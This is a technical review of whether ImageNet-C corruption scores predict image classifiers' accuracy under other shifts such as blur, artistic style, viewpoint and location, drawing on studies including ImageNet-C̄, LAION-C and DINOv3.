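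Other training methods in the same study affected the two scores differently. Semi-supervised training, which uses both labelled and unlabelled pictures, lowered corruption robustness from 0.58 to 0.45 but left out-of-domain robustness at 0.59. Adversarial training lowered corruption robustness from 0.66 to 0.62 and raised out-of-domain robustness from 0.60 to 0.63, although these two changes are small enough to be chance.

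*CNS-Bench*, which uses synthetic images whose shifts grow gradually, offers a little evidence on the other side. Within DeiT3, a family of transformers, model size had a partial correlation of −0.36 with accuracy under shift, controlling for clean accuracy. The larger models' gains under shift therefore came with their better clean accuracy, as they did for most of the older networks. DeiT3 has too few sizes to establish that the correlation is negative, and the result concerns model size, not the predictive value of corruptions.

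## Which kinds of shift does ImageNet-C predict, and which does it miss?

ImageNet-C predicts performance well on real photographs that are blurry, and perhaps on those with other kinds of pixel damage. It is less reliable for changes of artistic style and poor for changes of viewpoint or location. There is hardly any evidence on how well it predicts performance when only the background changes.

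*The Many Faces of Robustness* provides much of the evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the same methods on several kinds of shift. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a larger network, a version pretrained on about ten times as much labelled data (ImageNet-21K), and a version with self-attention modules, which help a network relate distant parts of a picture. They also tested adversarial training and several ways of distorting the training images. In the table, lower scores are better except for clothing, where higher is better.

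| Version of ResNet-50 | mCE on ImageNet-C | Error on real blurry photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Error on French storefronts | Clothing score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 65.8 | 54.8 | 62.8 | – | 58.3 |
| Self-attention | 70.0 | 56.5 | 63.2 | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 94.0 | 71.6 | 68.6 | – | – |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
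| Style transfer | 69.3 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | – | – |
| ResNet-152 instead | 69.3 | 54.3 | 58.7 | – | 57.1 |

The storefront and clothing photographs come with their own classes and training sets, so Hendrycks and colleagues trained separate networks for them. The results in the last two columns can therefore show whether a training method that helps on ImageNet-C also helps on these photographs, but not whether a particular network's ImageNet-C score predicts its accuracy on them. Basart's 2021 thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, covers the same datasets, but it is not independent confirmation because Basart was one of the researchers on the original study.

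### Pixel quality

Every method that lowered the mCE also lowered the error on the 1,000 real blurry photographs. Adversarial training made both worse.

Leaving out the adversarially trained network, which does badly on everything, the average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs correlates at 0.94 with the error on real blur across the other nine networks. Clean error correlates with it at only 0.25, but these networks' clean errors all fall between 21.7% and 25.4%, and such a narrow range makes it hard for clean accuracy to predict anything. Someone choosing between training methods for one network faces much the same situation, so ImageNet-C is useful for that choice.

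The gains are smaller on real photographs, however. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the average error on artificial blur by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but the error on real blur by only 7 points. Across the nine networks, each one-point drop in error on artificial blur corresponds to a drop of about a third of a point on real blur. The margin of error for 1,000 pictures is about three points, so the smallest gains, such as the 1.8 points from speckle noise, could be due to chance.

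Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that performance on ImageNet-C tracks performance on real-world corruptions in general. Their measurements support this for blur, but they did not collect real photographs with noise, snow or fog. The street-scene study suggests that the conclusion also holds for bad weather, but it tested segmentation rather than classification.

### Artistic style

Gains on ImageNet-C transfer partly to ImageNet-R. Across the nine networks other than the adversarially trained one, the correlation between ImageNet-R error and mCE is 0.82. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced ImageNet-R error by 10.7 points, although neither method adds drawings or paintings to the training data.

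But networks with about the same mCE can differ considerably on ImageNet-R. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K and training with AugMix each bring the mCE to about 65, but AugMix lowers the ImageNet-R error by 5.0 points and pretraining by only 1.1. Self-attention and a larger network each bring the mCE to about 70, but the ImageNet-R error is 63.2% with self-attention and 58.7% with the larger network.

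The largest mismatch between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R involves two versions of ResNeXt-101, a bigger network. The version trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has an mCE of 44.5 and an ImageNet-R error of 47.9%. The version pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures has a worse mCE, 51.7, but an ImageNet-R error of only 24.2%. Someone choosing by ImageNet-C would pick the version that makes about twice as many mistakes on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram has many artistic pictures, so ImageNet-R may not be much of a shift for the version pretrained on them.

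"The Many Faces of Robustness" presents its ImageNet-R results as evidence against an early claim by Taori and colleagues that methods that help on synthetic shifts do not help on natural ones. The results refute that general claim. They do not conflict with the near-zero correlation that Taori and colleagues found on ObjectNet, because ObjectNet contains ordinary photographs rather than renditions such as the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R.

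Adversarial training can move scores on ImageNet-C and the style tests in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues tested 55 models, including 11 networks that they trained adversarially. They also had an ordinary version of each of these 11 with the same design. The table gives the average change from the ordinary version to the adversarially trained one. The ImageNet-C score is 100 minus the mCE, so higher is better.

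| Test | Average change, in points | Networks that improved, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | −6.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet-C score | −9.5 | 1 |
| ObjectNet | −7.7 | 0 |
| ImageNet-V (viewpoint) | −6.6 | 0 |
| ImageNet-R | +7.0 | 10 |
| Stylized ImageNet | +4.7 | 11 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +3.4 | 8 |

Rejecting adversarial training because of its ImageNet-C scores would usually mean lower accuracy on drawings and paintings, such as those in ImageNet-R. The adversarially trained network of Hendrycks and colleagues did worse on ImageNet-R too, but it was unusually weak, with a clean error of 46.2%, compared with 33.9% for the corresponding ResNet-50 of Liu and colleagues.

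### Viewpoint, pose and background

ImageNet-V, which is unrelated to ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images of three-dimensional objects seen from unusual angles. An attack program searched for angles that mislead classifiers, so the set is partly adversarial. None of the 55 models reaches 30% accuracy on it.

In the adversarial training comparison, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V scores fall together, but clean accuracy also falls and may explain the shared drop. To check whether ImageNet-C predicts other scores beyond what clean accuracy does, one can take the 36 models without adversarial training from Liu and colleagues and calculate how strongly their ImageNet-C scores correlate with their other scores, before and after controlling for clean accuracy.

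| Test | Correlation with ImageNet-C | Controlling for clean accuracy | The same, without three transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet-V (viewpoint) | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| ObjectNet | 0.91 | −0.47 | −0.06 |

After controlling for clean accuracy, ImageNet-C scores still help somewhat to predict performance under shifts in style, but they barely help with shifts in viewpoint. The raw correlations are all above 0.9, but they also reflect differences in clean accuracy.

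The last column leaves out three vision transformers trained only on the usual ImageNet training set. They do much better on ImageNet-C than convolutional networks of the same clean accuracy, but worse on ObjectNet. The middle-sized one beats ResNet-50 by 11.0 points on ImageNet-C and trails it by 4.7 on ObjectNet. The negative correlation for ObjectNet comes almost entirely from these three models, and without them the result agrees with the near-zero correlation in effective robustness.

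With 36 models, a value below about 0.33 could easily be chance, and the real threshold is higher because many of the models are related. The correction also assumes linear relations. The strong result for Stylized ImageNet may depend on having many network designs in the pool. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* compares 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in training. Most of its benchmarks correlate with each other, but Stylized ImageNet is an exception. Many of the 48 networks are adversarially trained, which probably contributes to the difference.

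Models with almost the same ImageNet-C score can perform differently on other shifted test sets. In the study by Liu and colleagues, an ordinary ConvNeXt-S (a modern convolutional network) and a Swin-S (a transformer) pretrained on ImageNet-21K have almost the same clean accuracy (83.2% and 83.3%) and ImageNet-C score (50.5 and 50.6). But the Swin-S is 3.5 points more accurate on ImageNet-V, 2.8 on ObjectNet and 5.2 on ImageNet-R, and 4.6 points less accurate on Stylized ImageNet.

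DeepFashion Remixed, the source of the clothing scores, changes viewpoint and pose without an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on 48,000 photographs in which the clothes were of medium size, partly hidden, seen from the side or back, and not zoomed in. Each of the eight test sets changed one of these properties. Because a picture may show several garments, the score is mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks the garments that are present above those that are not. The standard ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on photographs like its training data and an average of 55.1 on the shifted sets.

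No method closed much of this gap. Across the nine networks tested, the score on ordinary photographs correlates at 0.94 with the average score under shift, so the methods that helped under shift were mostly those that also helped on ordinary photographs. Of the four augmentation methods tested on clothing, DeepAugment has the lowest mCE on ImageNet-C, but it did worse than AugMix and style transfer when the clothing photographs shifted.

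Results on the individual shifts vary more. For clothes that nobody is wearing, the score rises from 50.5 to 54.6 with DeepAugment, 57.3 with AugMix and 63.0 with ImageNet-21K pretraining. For small garments, the standard network's score of 39.4 falls to 38.3 with DeepAugment and rises to 40.0 with pretraining. For heavily hidden garments, style transfer raises the score from 41.2 to 43.2, slightly more than a method that deletes rectangles from the training images to imitate hidden areas.

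Gains on ImageNet-C may carry over so weakly to DeepFashion Remixed partly because its pictures can have several labels, and not only because of the type of shift. Basart writes that almost all earlier robustness techniques failed to generalise to such tasks. A test with the same changes of viewpoint but one label per picture would settle which explanation is right.

The effect of background is even harder to assess because ObjectNet varies it together with rotation and viewpoint, so we can't tell from a low score which change caused the mistakes. ImageNet-C scores are only weakly related to ObjectNet scores, so ImageNet-C probably doesn't predict performance well for all three changes, but it could still do so for one of them.

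### Place and time

Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetView StoreFronts by cropping pictures of shops from Google's street photographs and sorting them into 20 kinds of business. They trained networks on 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set changed only one of the camera, the year or the country.

| ResNet-50's error (%) | Standard | AugMix | Speckle noise | Style transfer | DeepAugment |
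|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions | 27.2 | 26.6 | 28.5 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Old camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 31.3 | 31.2 |
| Taken in 2018 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Taken in 2017 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Taken in France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 59.1 |

A different camera or year adds at most 1.4 points to the error, which leaves little for a proxy to predict, but a different country roughly doubles the error. All five networks have error rates 28.6 to 29.5 points higher on French images than on North American ones, even though the same methods' mCEs on ImageNet-C range from 60.4 to 76.7. DeepAugment, the best of the five on ImageNet-C, makes more mistakes on the French images than the standard network does.

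Error under the same conditions as in training predicts error on the French images almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, though only five networks were tested. Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each version of the data for only 30 days, so they tested only image distortions and could not find out whether pretraining or a larger network would help. For someone moving a classifier to a new country, these results give no reason to use ImageNet-C instead of labelled photographs from that country.

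Hendrycks and colleagues themselves conclude that "no evaluated method consistently improves robustness", and recommend testing ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

### Fine detail and coarse shape

ImageNet-C's corruptions change fine detail, contrast or colour but mostly preserve the object, its pose and its surroundings, which would explain most of these results. A network can score better on ImageNet-C by tolerating damaged pixels, without learning to recognise a chair from below or a French pharmacy. That tolerance should help with blurry photographs, and partly with drawings, whose textures differ from those in photographs. This explanation is an inference from the scores above, which don't show which parts of a picture a network uses.

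One way to test it is to split images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are broad, smooth changes across a picture, and high frequencies are fine details such as edges and texture. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured what share of a corruption is high-frequency. If X is the original image and C(X) the corrupted one, the share is

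$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

where H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Noise changes high frequencies much more than fog and contrast do, relative to how little high-frequency content natural images have. Blur mostly removes high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues then changed which frequencies ResNet-50 could rely on. They trained one version on images with Gaussian noise, which makes fine detail less reliable, and put filters in front of two other versions. The table gives accuracy on some of the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions they tested.

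| Images | Standard | Trained with noise | High frequencies removed | Lowest frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9 | 57.4 | 52.4 | 47.9 |

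Networks that rely less on fine detail do better under noise, blur and pixelation, but worse in fog and at low contrast. Removing the lowest frequencies has the opposite effect. Yin and colleagues controlled the frequencies themselves, so these results are direct evidence about the mechanism. A better average can mislead someone whose camera works in fog, because training with noise raises average accuracy by 6.5 points but lowers accuracy in fog by almost 10.

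Frequency does not explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on small CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise that had the same frequency profile as fog. This lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have helped if only frequency mattered. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse structure, because natural images hold most of their information in low frequencies.

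The frequency account also fits the effects of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues blurred images with a filter and recorded how much fine detail each network needed to recognise a picture. Adversarially trained networks needed less. For ResNet-50, the average filter width at which it first gave the right answer fell from 32.1 to 22.8, where a narrower filter keeps less detail. They infer that these networks rely more on shape, which would explain their better results on drawings and stylized pictures. The same networks do worse on unusual viewpoints. This may be because turning an object changes its outline, so relying on shape doesn't help, but the networks' lower accuracy on clean images may be enough to explain it.

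More recently, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched individual classes for "frequency shortcuts", small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise the class. Their program divides an image's frequencies into blocks, tries many random selections of 60% of the blocks, and keeps those that let the network classify best. After six rounds with ever smaller blocks, about 5% of the frequencies are left. If a network still recognises most pictures of a class from these alone, the class has a shortcut. An extreme case is "window screen", which ResNet-18 recognises in 66% of ordinary pictures but 94% of the filtered ones.

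Most of the shortcuts correspond to textures. In the four networks tested, classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-Sketch the two groups were about equal, and on ImageNet-R the classes with shortcuts did worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network can do well on ImageNet-C by relying on textures that survive the corruptions, but fail on drawings, which lack those textures.

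This supports the idea that ImageNet-C leaves useful cues in place, but the comparison is between classes, not networks. Classes with shortcuts may simply be easier, which would explain their higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C but not why the order reverses on ImageNet-R. Wang and colleagues also averaged over all the corruptions. Strong noise and blur destroy fine texture, while a brightness change hardly affects it, so their result may hold for only some corruptions.

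A network's preference for texture or shape does not predict how well it copes with shifts in general, either. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* measures whether 48 ResNet-50s go by shape or texture when the two conflict, how well they recognise images with only high or only low frequencies, and which frequencies are most sensitive to added noise. Each measurement was related to performance on some tests but not others, often with many exceptions. A stronger preference for shape went with lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest. Networks that did well on high frequencies alone tended to generalise better, which contradicts the idea that relying on fine detail is always a weakness.

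## Does ImageNet-C still work for models trained on similar images?

ImageNet-C still distinguishes between models trained on images like its own corrupted ones, but it predicts their performance on other shifts less well. A model may do well on blurred images because it handles unfamiliar images well in general, or because its training included something like blur. Only the first is a reason to expect good results on other shifts.

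If familiar corruptions raised every model's score by the same amount, ImageNet-C would still rank the models correctly. The trouble is that some models gain more than others. Suppose a model's score is g + t, where g is its general robustness and t is its gain from familiar corruptions, and suppose t is unrelated to g and to the target. Then the score's correlation with the target shrinks by the factor

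$$\frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_t^2}}$$

where the σs are standard deviations across models. If g and t vary equally, a correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.57.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saw this risk in 2019. They discouraged researchers from training on the benchmark's 75 corruption settings, because doing so would make people overestimate a model's robustness, and asked anyone who did to state it clearly. They allowed extra training sets, cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. Researchers can therefore still train on distortions that look much like the 15 corruptions, or on web collections full of real blurred photographs.

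### Training on look-alike distortions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that training on images that look like the test distortions can greatly reduce errors. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one kind of image change at a time, overlaying several changed copies of each picture, and tested them under motion blur, which none had seen in training. Overlaid copies of a shifted picture look blurred, and the networks trained on shifts, shears and rotations made far fewer mistakes than an ordinary network, while training on colour changes didn't help.

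To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues took an ordinarily trained network and recorded the features in its last hidden layer, written f̂(x) for an image x. They describe a transformation t by the average change it makes to these features:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

They then draw a large sample A of the distortions that a training method produces, and find the one closest to the average effect of the test corruption c:

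$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A}\ \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

The minimal sample distance uses the closest distortion rather than the average one because a network seems to need only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

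They computed the distance for 512 training schemes, one for every combination of nine common transformations. Schemes with a smaller distance tended to have a lower error, with a Spearman correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary pictures. Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training is therefore not enough to keep a test independent.

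### ImageNet-C̄

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ to find out how much of the progress on ImageNet-C would carry over to dissimilar corruptions. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, noise, colour distortions and effects that hide parts of the picture, each at ten strengths. From these they generated many candidate suites, each about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. The new suite consists of the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C, each at five severities. They fixed this procedure before looking at the results of any training method, so they did not pick corruptions to make particular methods fail.

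The next table shows ResNet-50's average error on the two suites. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of distortions, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. The other methods were described earlier.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain over standard, ImageNet-C | Gain over standard, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
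| Stylized images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its advantage on ImageNet-C̄. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are almost tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on ImageNet-C̄, where Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its gain. The last three networks were pretrained with different settings, so their gains over the standard network are approximate.

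The two suites still rank 24 of the 28 pairs of methods in the same order (Kendall's tau = 0.71), and one of the four reversals is by a tenth of a point. ImageNet-C therefore exaggerates the gains more than it misranks the methods. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix remains the best by a clear margin.

The standard network has nearly the same error on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄, so ImageNet-C̄ is not simply harder. Five networks that owe their robustness mainly to something other than data augmentation also have similar error on both, with changes between −3.4 and +1.1 points. However, one of the five was trained with Noisy Student, a procedure that includes some augmentation, and its advantage over an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 shrinks from 3.6 points on ImageNet-C to 1.2 on ImageNet-C̄.

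Scores on the new suite also depend on which corruptions it happens to include. Most of the benefit of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian comes from two of the ten corruptions, a checkerboard pattern and noise resembling impulse noise. Without those two, networks trained with these methods have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, practically the same as the standard network's 57.4%. Mintun and colleagues recommend reserving a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, as one would with any other test data. ImageNet-C's held-out corruptions are too similar to the scored ones to serve this purpose.

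Mintun and colleagues also suggest that gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real photographs only where the real damage looks like the synthetic damage, which would explain why studies disagree about whether such gains carry over. They did not test this on real photographs, but it fits the close relation between results on artificial and real blur, and the weak relation between results on ImageNet-C and results under changes of viewpoint.

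### Adapting a model to the test images

A model can also become familiar with the corruptions during the test itself. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal signal and divide by a standard deviation. The network normally uses values estimated from its training images, and these no longer fit when noise or fog changes the signals. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, re-estimated them from the corrupted images, without using any labels:

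$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here μ_s is the mean from training, μ_t is the mean over n test images, and N sets how much weight the training mean gets. The variance is computed with the same formula.

Adapting an ordinary ResNet-50 to the corrupted test images lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 71.4 with one image at a time, to 65.0 with batches of eight, and to 62.2 with all 50,000 images that shared a corruption and severity. At 62.2, the adapted network beats unadapted networks trained with AugMix (65.3) or ANT (63.4) without being retrained, so adapted and unadapted scores are not comparable.

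Subtracting a constant would not fix this, because some networks gain more from adaptation than others. ANT's mCE is 1.9 points better than AugMix's without adaptation but 2.6 points worse with it (53.6 against 51.0). Someone comparing published mCEs should first check whether each model could use other test images, and how many.

The benefit of adaptation also carries over unevenly to other test sets. It cut ResNet-50's error by 3.9 points on ImageNet-R and 2.2 on ObjectNet, but did not help on ImageNet-V2, and error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%. Predictions of these results based on the adapted mCE would be too optimistic.

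Which score is more relevant depends on whether successive images have the same kind of damage. Schneider and colleagues point out that this happens with a medical scanner or a car in a sandstorm, so a model could adapt to the damage. When they shuffled ImageNet-C's corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. For a service that receives unrelated photographs from many users, the unadapted score is the better guide.

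Pretraining on a very large image collection removed the benefit of adaptation. Adaptation lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7, but it lowered the mCE of the same design pretrained on Instagram pictures only from 51.7 to 51.6, and it made a larger version worse. Schneider and colleagues infer that such pretraining may already have removed much of the shift between clean and corrupted images inside the network.

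### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) go further in *LAION-C*. They argue that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer a distribution shift for models trained on LAION and similar web collections, because these collections already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A high score may then reflect what was in the training data.

The LAION-C paper gives three pieces of evidence suggesting that LAION, a large training set of web images, already contains images like those in ImageNet-C. Searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms easily turned up similar pictures. Models also scored much lower on the new LAION-C suite than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same classes. The third piece of evidence is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of a network's features for two sets of images and is smaller when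 they are more alike. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

The search is convincing, but it doesn't show how common such pictures are. They might not need to be common, since the networks in Mintun and colleagues' mixing experiment needed so few noisy examples. A suite's difficulty is weaker evidence, because a suite can be hard when it destroys information in the images. The distance of 40 is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for undamaged ImageNet photographs.

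There is also some evidence against the claim. In the pool of 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language models were less robust to corruptions than the same image networks trained on labels. If seeing damaged pictures on the web were enough to do well on ImageNet-C, we would expect the opposite.

LAION-C has six distortions, designed to be rare even on the web. Li and colleagues applied them at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 131,040 images. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test. With 16 classes, random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. They tuned the strengths so that, at the highest one, either people or a medium-sized transformer would do no better than guessing.

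The study evaluated 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose among 16 icons. Each student saw two of the distortions, so only about six students saw each distortion.

| Distortion | What it does | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
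| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 28.0 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent lines | 18.8 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | Displaces regions and colour channels | 20.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 23.4 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
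| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other pictures | 7.0 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| Average | | 19.9 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

EVA-G, a very large transformer, had the highest average. GPT-4o reached 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. The ResNet-50 was trained with the A1 recipe, which is associated with very poor corruption robustness in the pool of 326 models, so its scores may not be typical of ResNet-50.

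The best models match or beat the best people overall on LAION-C, but apparently by different means, since their mistakes overlap only modestly with people's. At the highest strength, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models then rely on the visible background. Such a model would score higher on LAION-C without getting better at recognising objects in unusual surroundings, such as those in ObjectNet.

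To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified, Li and colleagues trained a large transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. The distorted pictures therefore do contain enough information. But LAION-C would quickly become less useful as a measure of general robustness if developers trained on its distortions, so Li and colleagues ask them not to.

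The published figures for geometric shapes and stickers need checking because two tables disagree. One table lists ViT-H's scores before this extra training as 64.4% on geometric shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but its scores at each distortion strength in another table average 12% and 45%. The comparison with people does not depend on these two distortions. Over the other four, a second EVA model averages 70.9%, compared with 63.9% for the best people.

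### Is ImageNet-C saturating?

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Li and colleagues observe that average accuracy on ImageNet-C now stays near or above 60%, and that scores level off on the 16-class version. They also report that the scores of nine models pretrained on LAION have a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other shifted test sets.

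An accuracy of 60% among 1,000 classes leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the evidence for saturation comes mainly from the 16-class version. The 27-point figure is also a doubtful measure of how much models differ. Four LAION-pretrained models with full results have average accuracies between 36.4% and 57.3% on LAION-C, with a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The 27-point figure covers all the distortion strengths, so it probably includes the difference between easy and hard images.

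The argument is stronger for the best models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for its largest network, whose clean error is 11.6%. The 19.6 could be mCE or a plain average error. If it is mCE, the average error on corrupted images is about 15.5%, so the corruptions add only about four points. If it is a plain average, they add eight. Either way, the corruptions account for less than half of this network's error. But the nine networks in the same table range from 19.6 to 40.0, so ImageNet-C still distinguishes between them.

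Even if ImageNet-C is saturated, it can still matter to someone whose images have the kinds of corruption it tests, because they don't care whether a model's robustness comes from web data or from a clever training method.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) shows that familiar kinds of image corruption can still lower accuracy. It tested models that answer questions about pictures, using 49 kinds of image change. Across nine models, mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy on MMBench, a set of questions about what a picture shows, by 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Only three severe corruptions did more harm than turning the picture upside down. Two of them, elastic distortion and zoom blur, are types found in ImageNet-C, while the third, upsampling, is not. These results are not ImageNet-C scores, because the study used its own severity levels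 and a different task.

Artificial corruptions can also help predict which pictures a classifier will get wrong under real damage. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers, including models trained on images with text, on photographs of 1,000 ImageNet pictures shown on a screen or printed on paper. For each classifier, they took the pictures it classified correctly when undamaged and ranked them by how much probability it gave the right class under nine synthetic corruptions. Under mild conditions, the 20% of pictures with the lowest probability included 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints, compared with 58% and 36% when pictures were ranked by the classifier's confidence on the undamaged versions.

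This is evidence that synthetic corruptions are still informative about real ones, but it concerns which pictures a given model will get wrong. Choosing between models requires predicting each model's overall performance, and Wei and colleagues report a different outcome when they combine the responses to do that.

### Does a harder suite predict more?

Li and colleagues recommend LAION-C as a better proxy for recognising objects under unexpected distortions. They base this recommendation on how they built the benchmark and do not compare its scores with accuracy on natural shifts, so it is unknown whether LAION-C predicts accuracy on ObjectNet or ImageNet-R better than ImageNet-C does.

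Li and colleagues compare how LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's coefficient is 0.66, so the two suites rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Li and colleagues take the remaining disagreement as a sign that LAION-C exposes weaknesses that ImageNet-C misses. The disagreement could equally come from factors that matter only for LAION-C, such as the use of backgrounds. Deciding between these explanations would require results on a third, natural test set.

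Clean accuracy also predicts much of the LAION-C ranking. Of the 16 vision models with full published results, ten have a clean accuracy above 85%, and among those ten, Kendall's coefficient between clean accuracy and LAION-C is 0.72. This is not directly comparable with the 0.66, which comes from a different pool, but it means that both ImageNet-C and any new suite need evidence that they add information beyond clean accuracy.

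### Large pretrained models

No study appears to have repeated the older correlation analyses on the large pretrained models of 2025 and 2026. The closest substitute is the comparison in *DINOv3* of nine networks, each with fixed pretrained weights and a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. The last column below averages accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and excludes ImageNet-C.

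| Network | Learned from | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | Images and text | 89.3 | 22.7 | 83.0 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 88.4 | 19.6 | 81.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1 | 30.0 | 81.8 |
| EVA-CLIP | Images and text | 87.9 | 33.0 | 76.4 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Other networks' features | 88.0 | 27.1 | 76.2 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 87.3 | 24.1 | 74.8 |
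| AIMv2 | Images and text | 87.9 | 29.5 | 74.5 |
| Web-DINO | Images alone | 85.9 | 31.2 | 71.6 |
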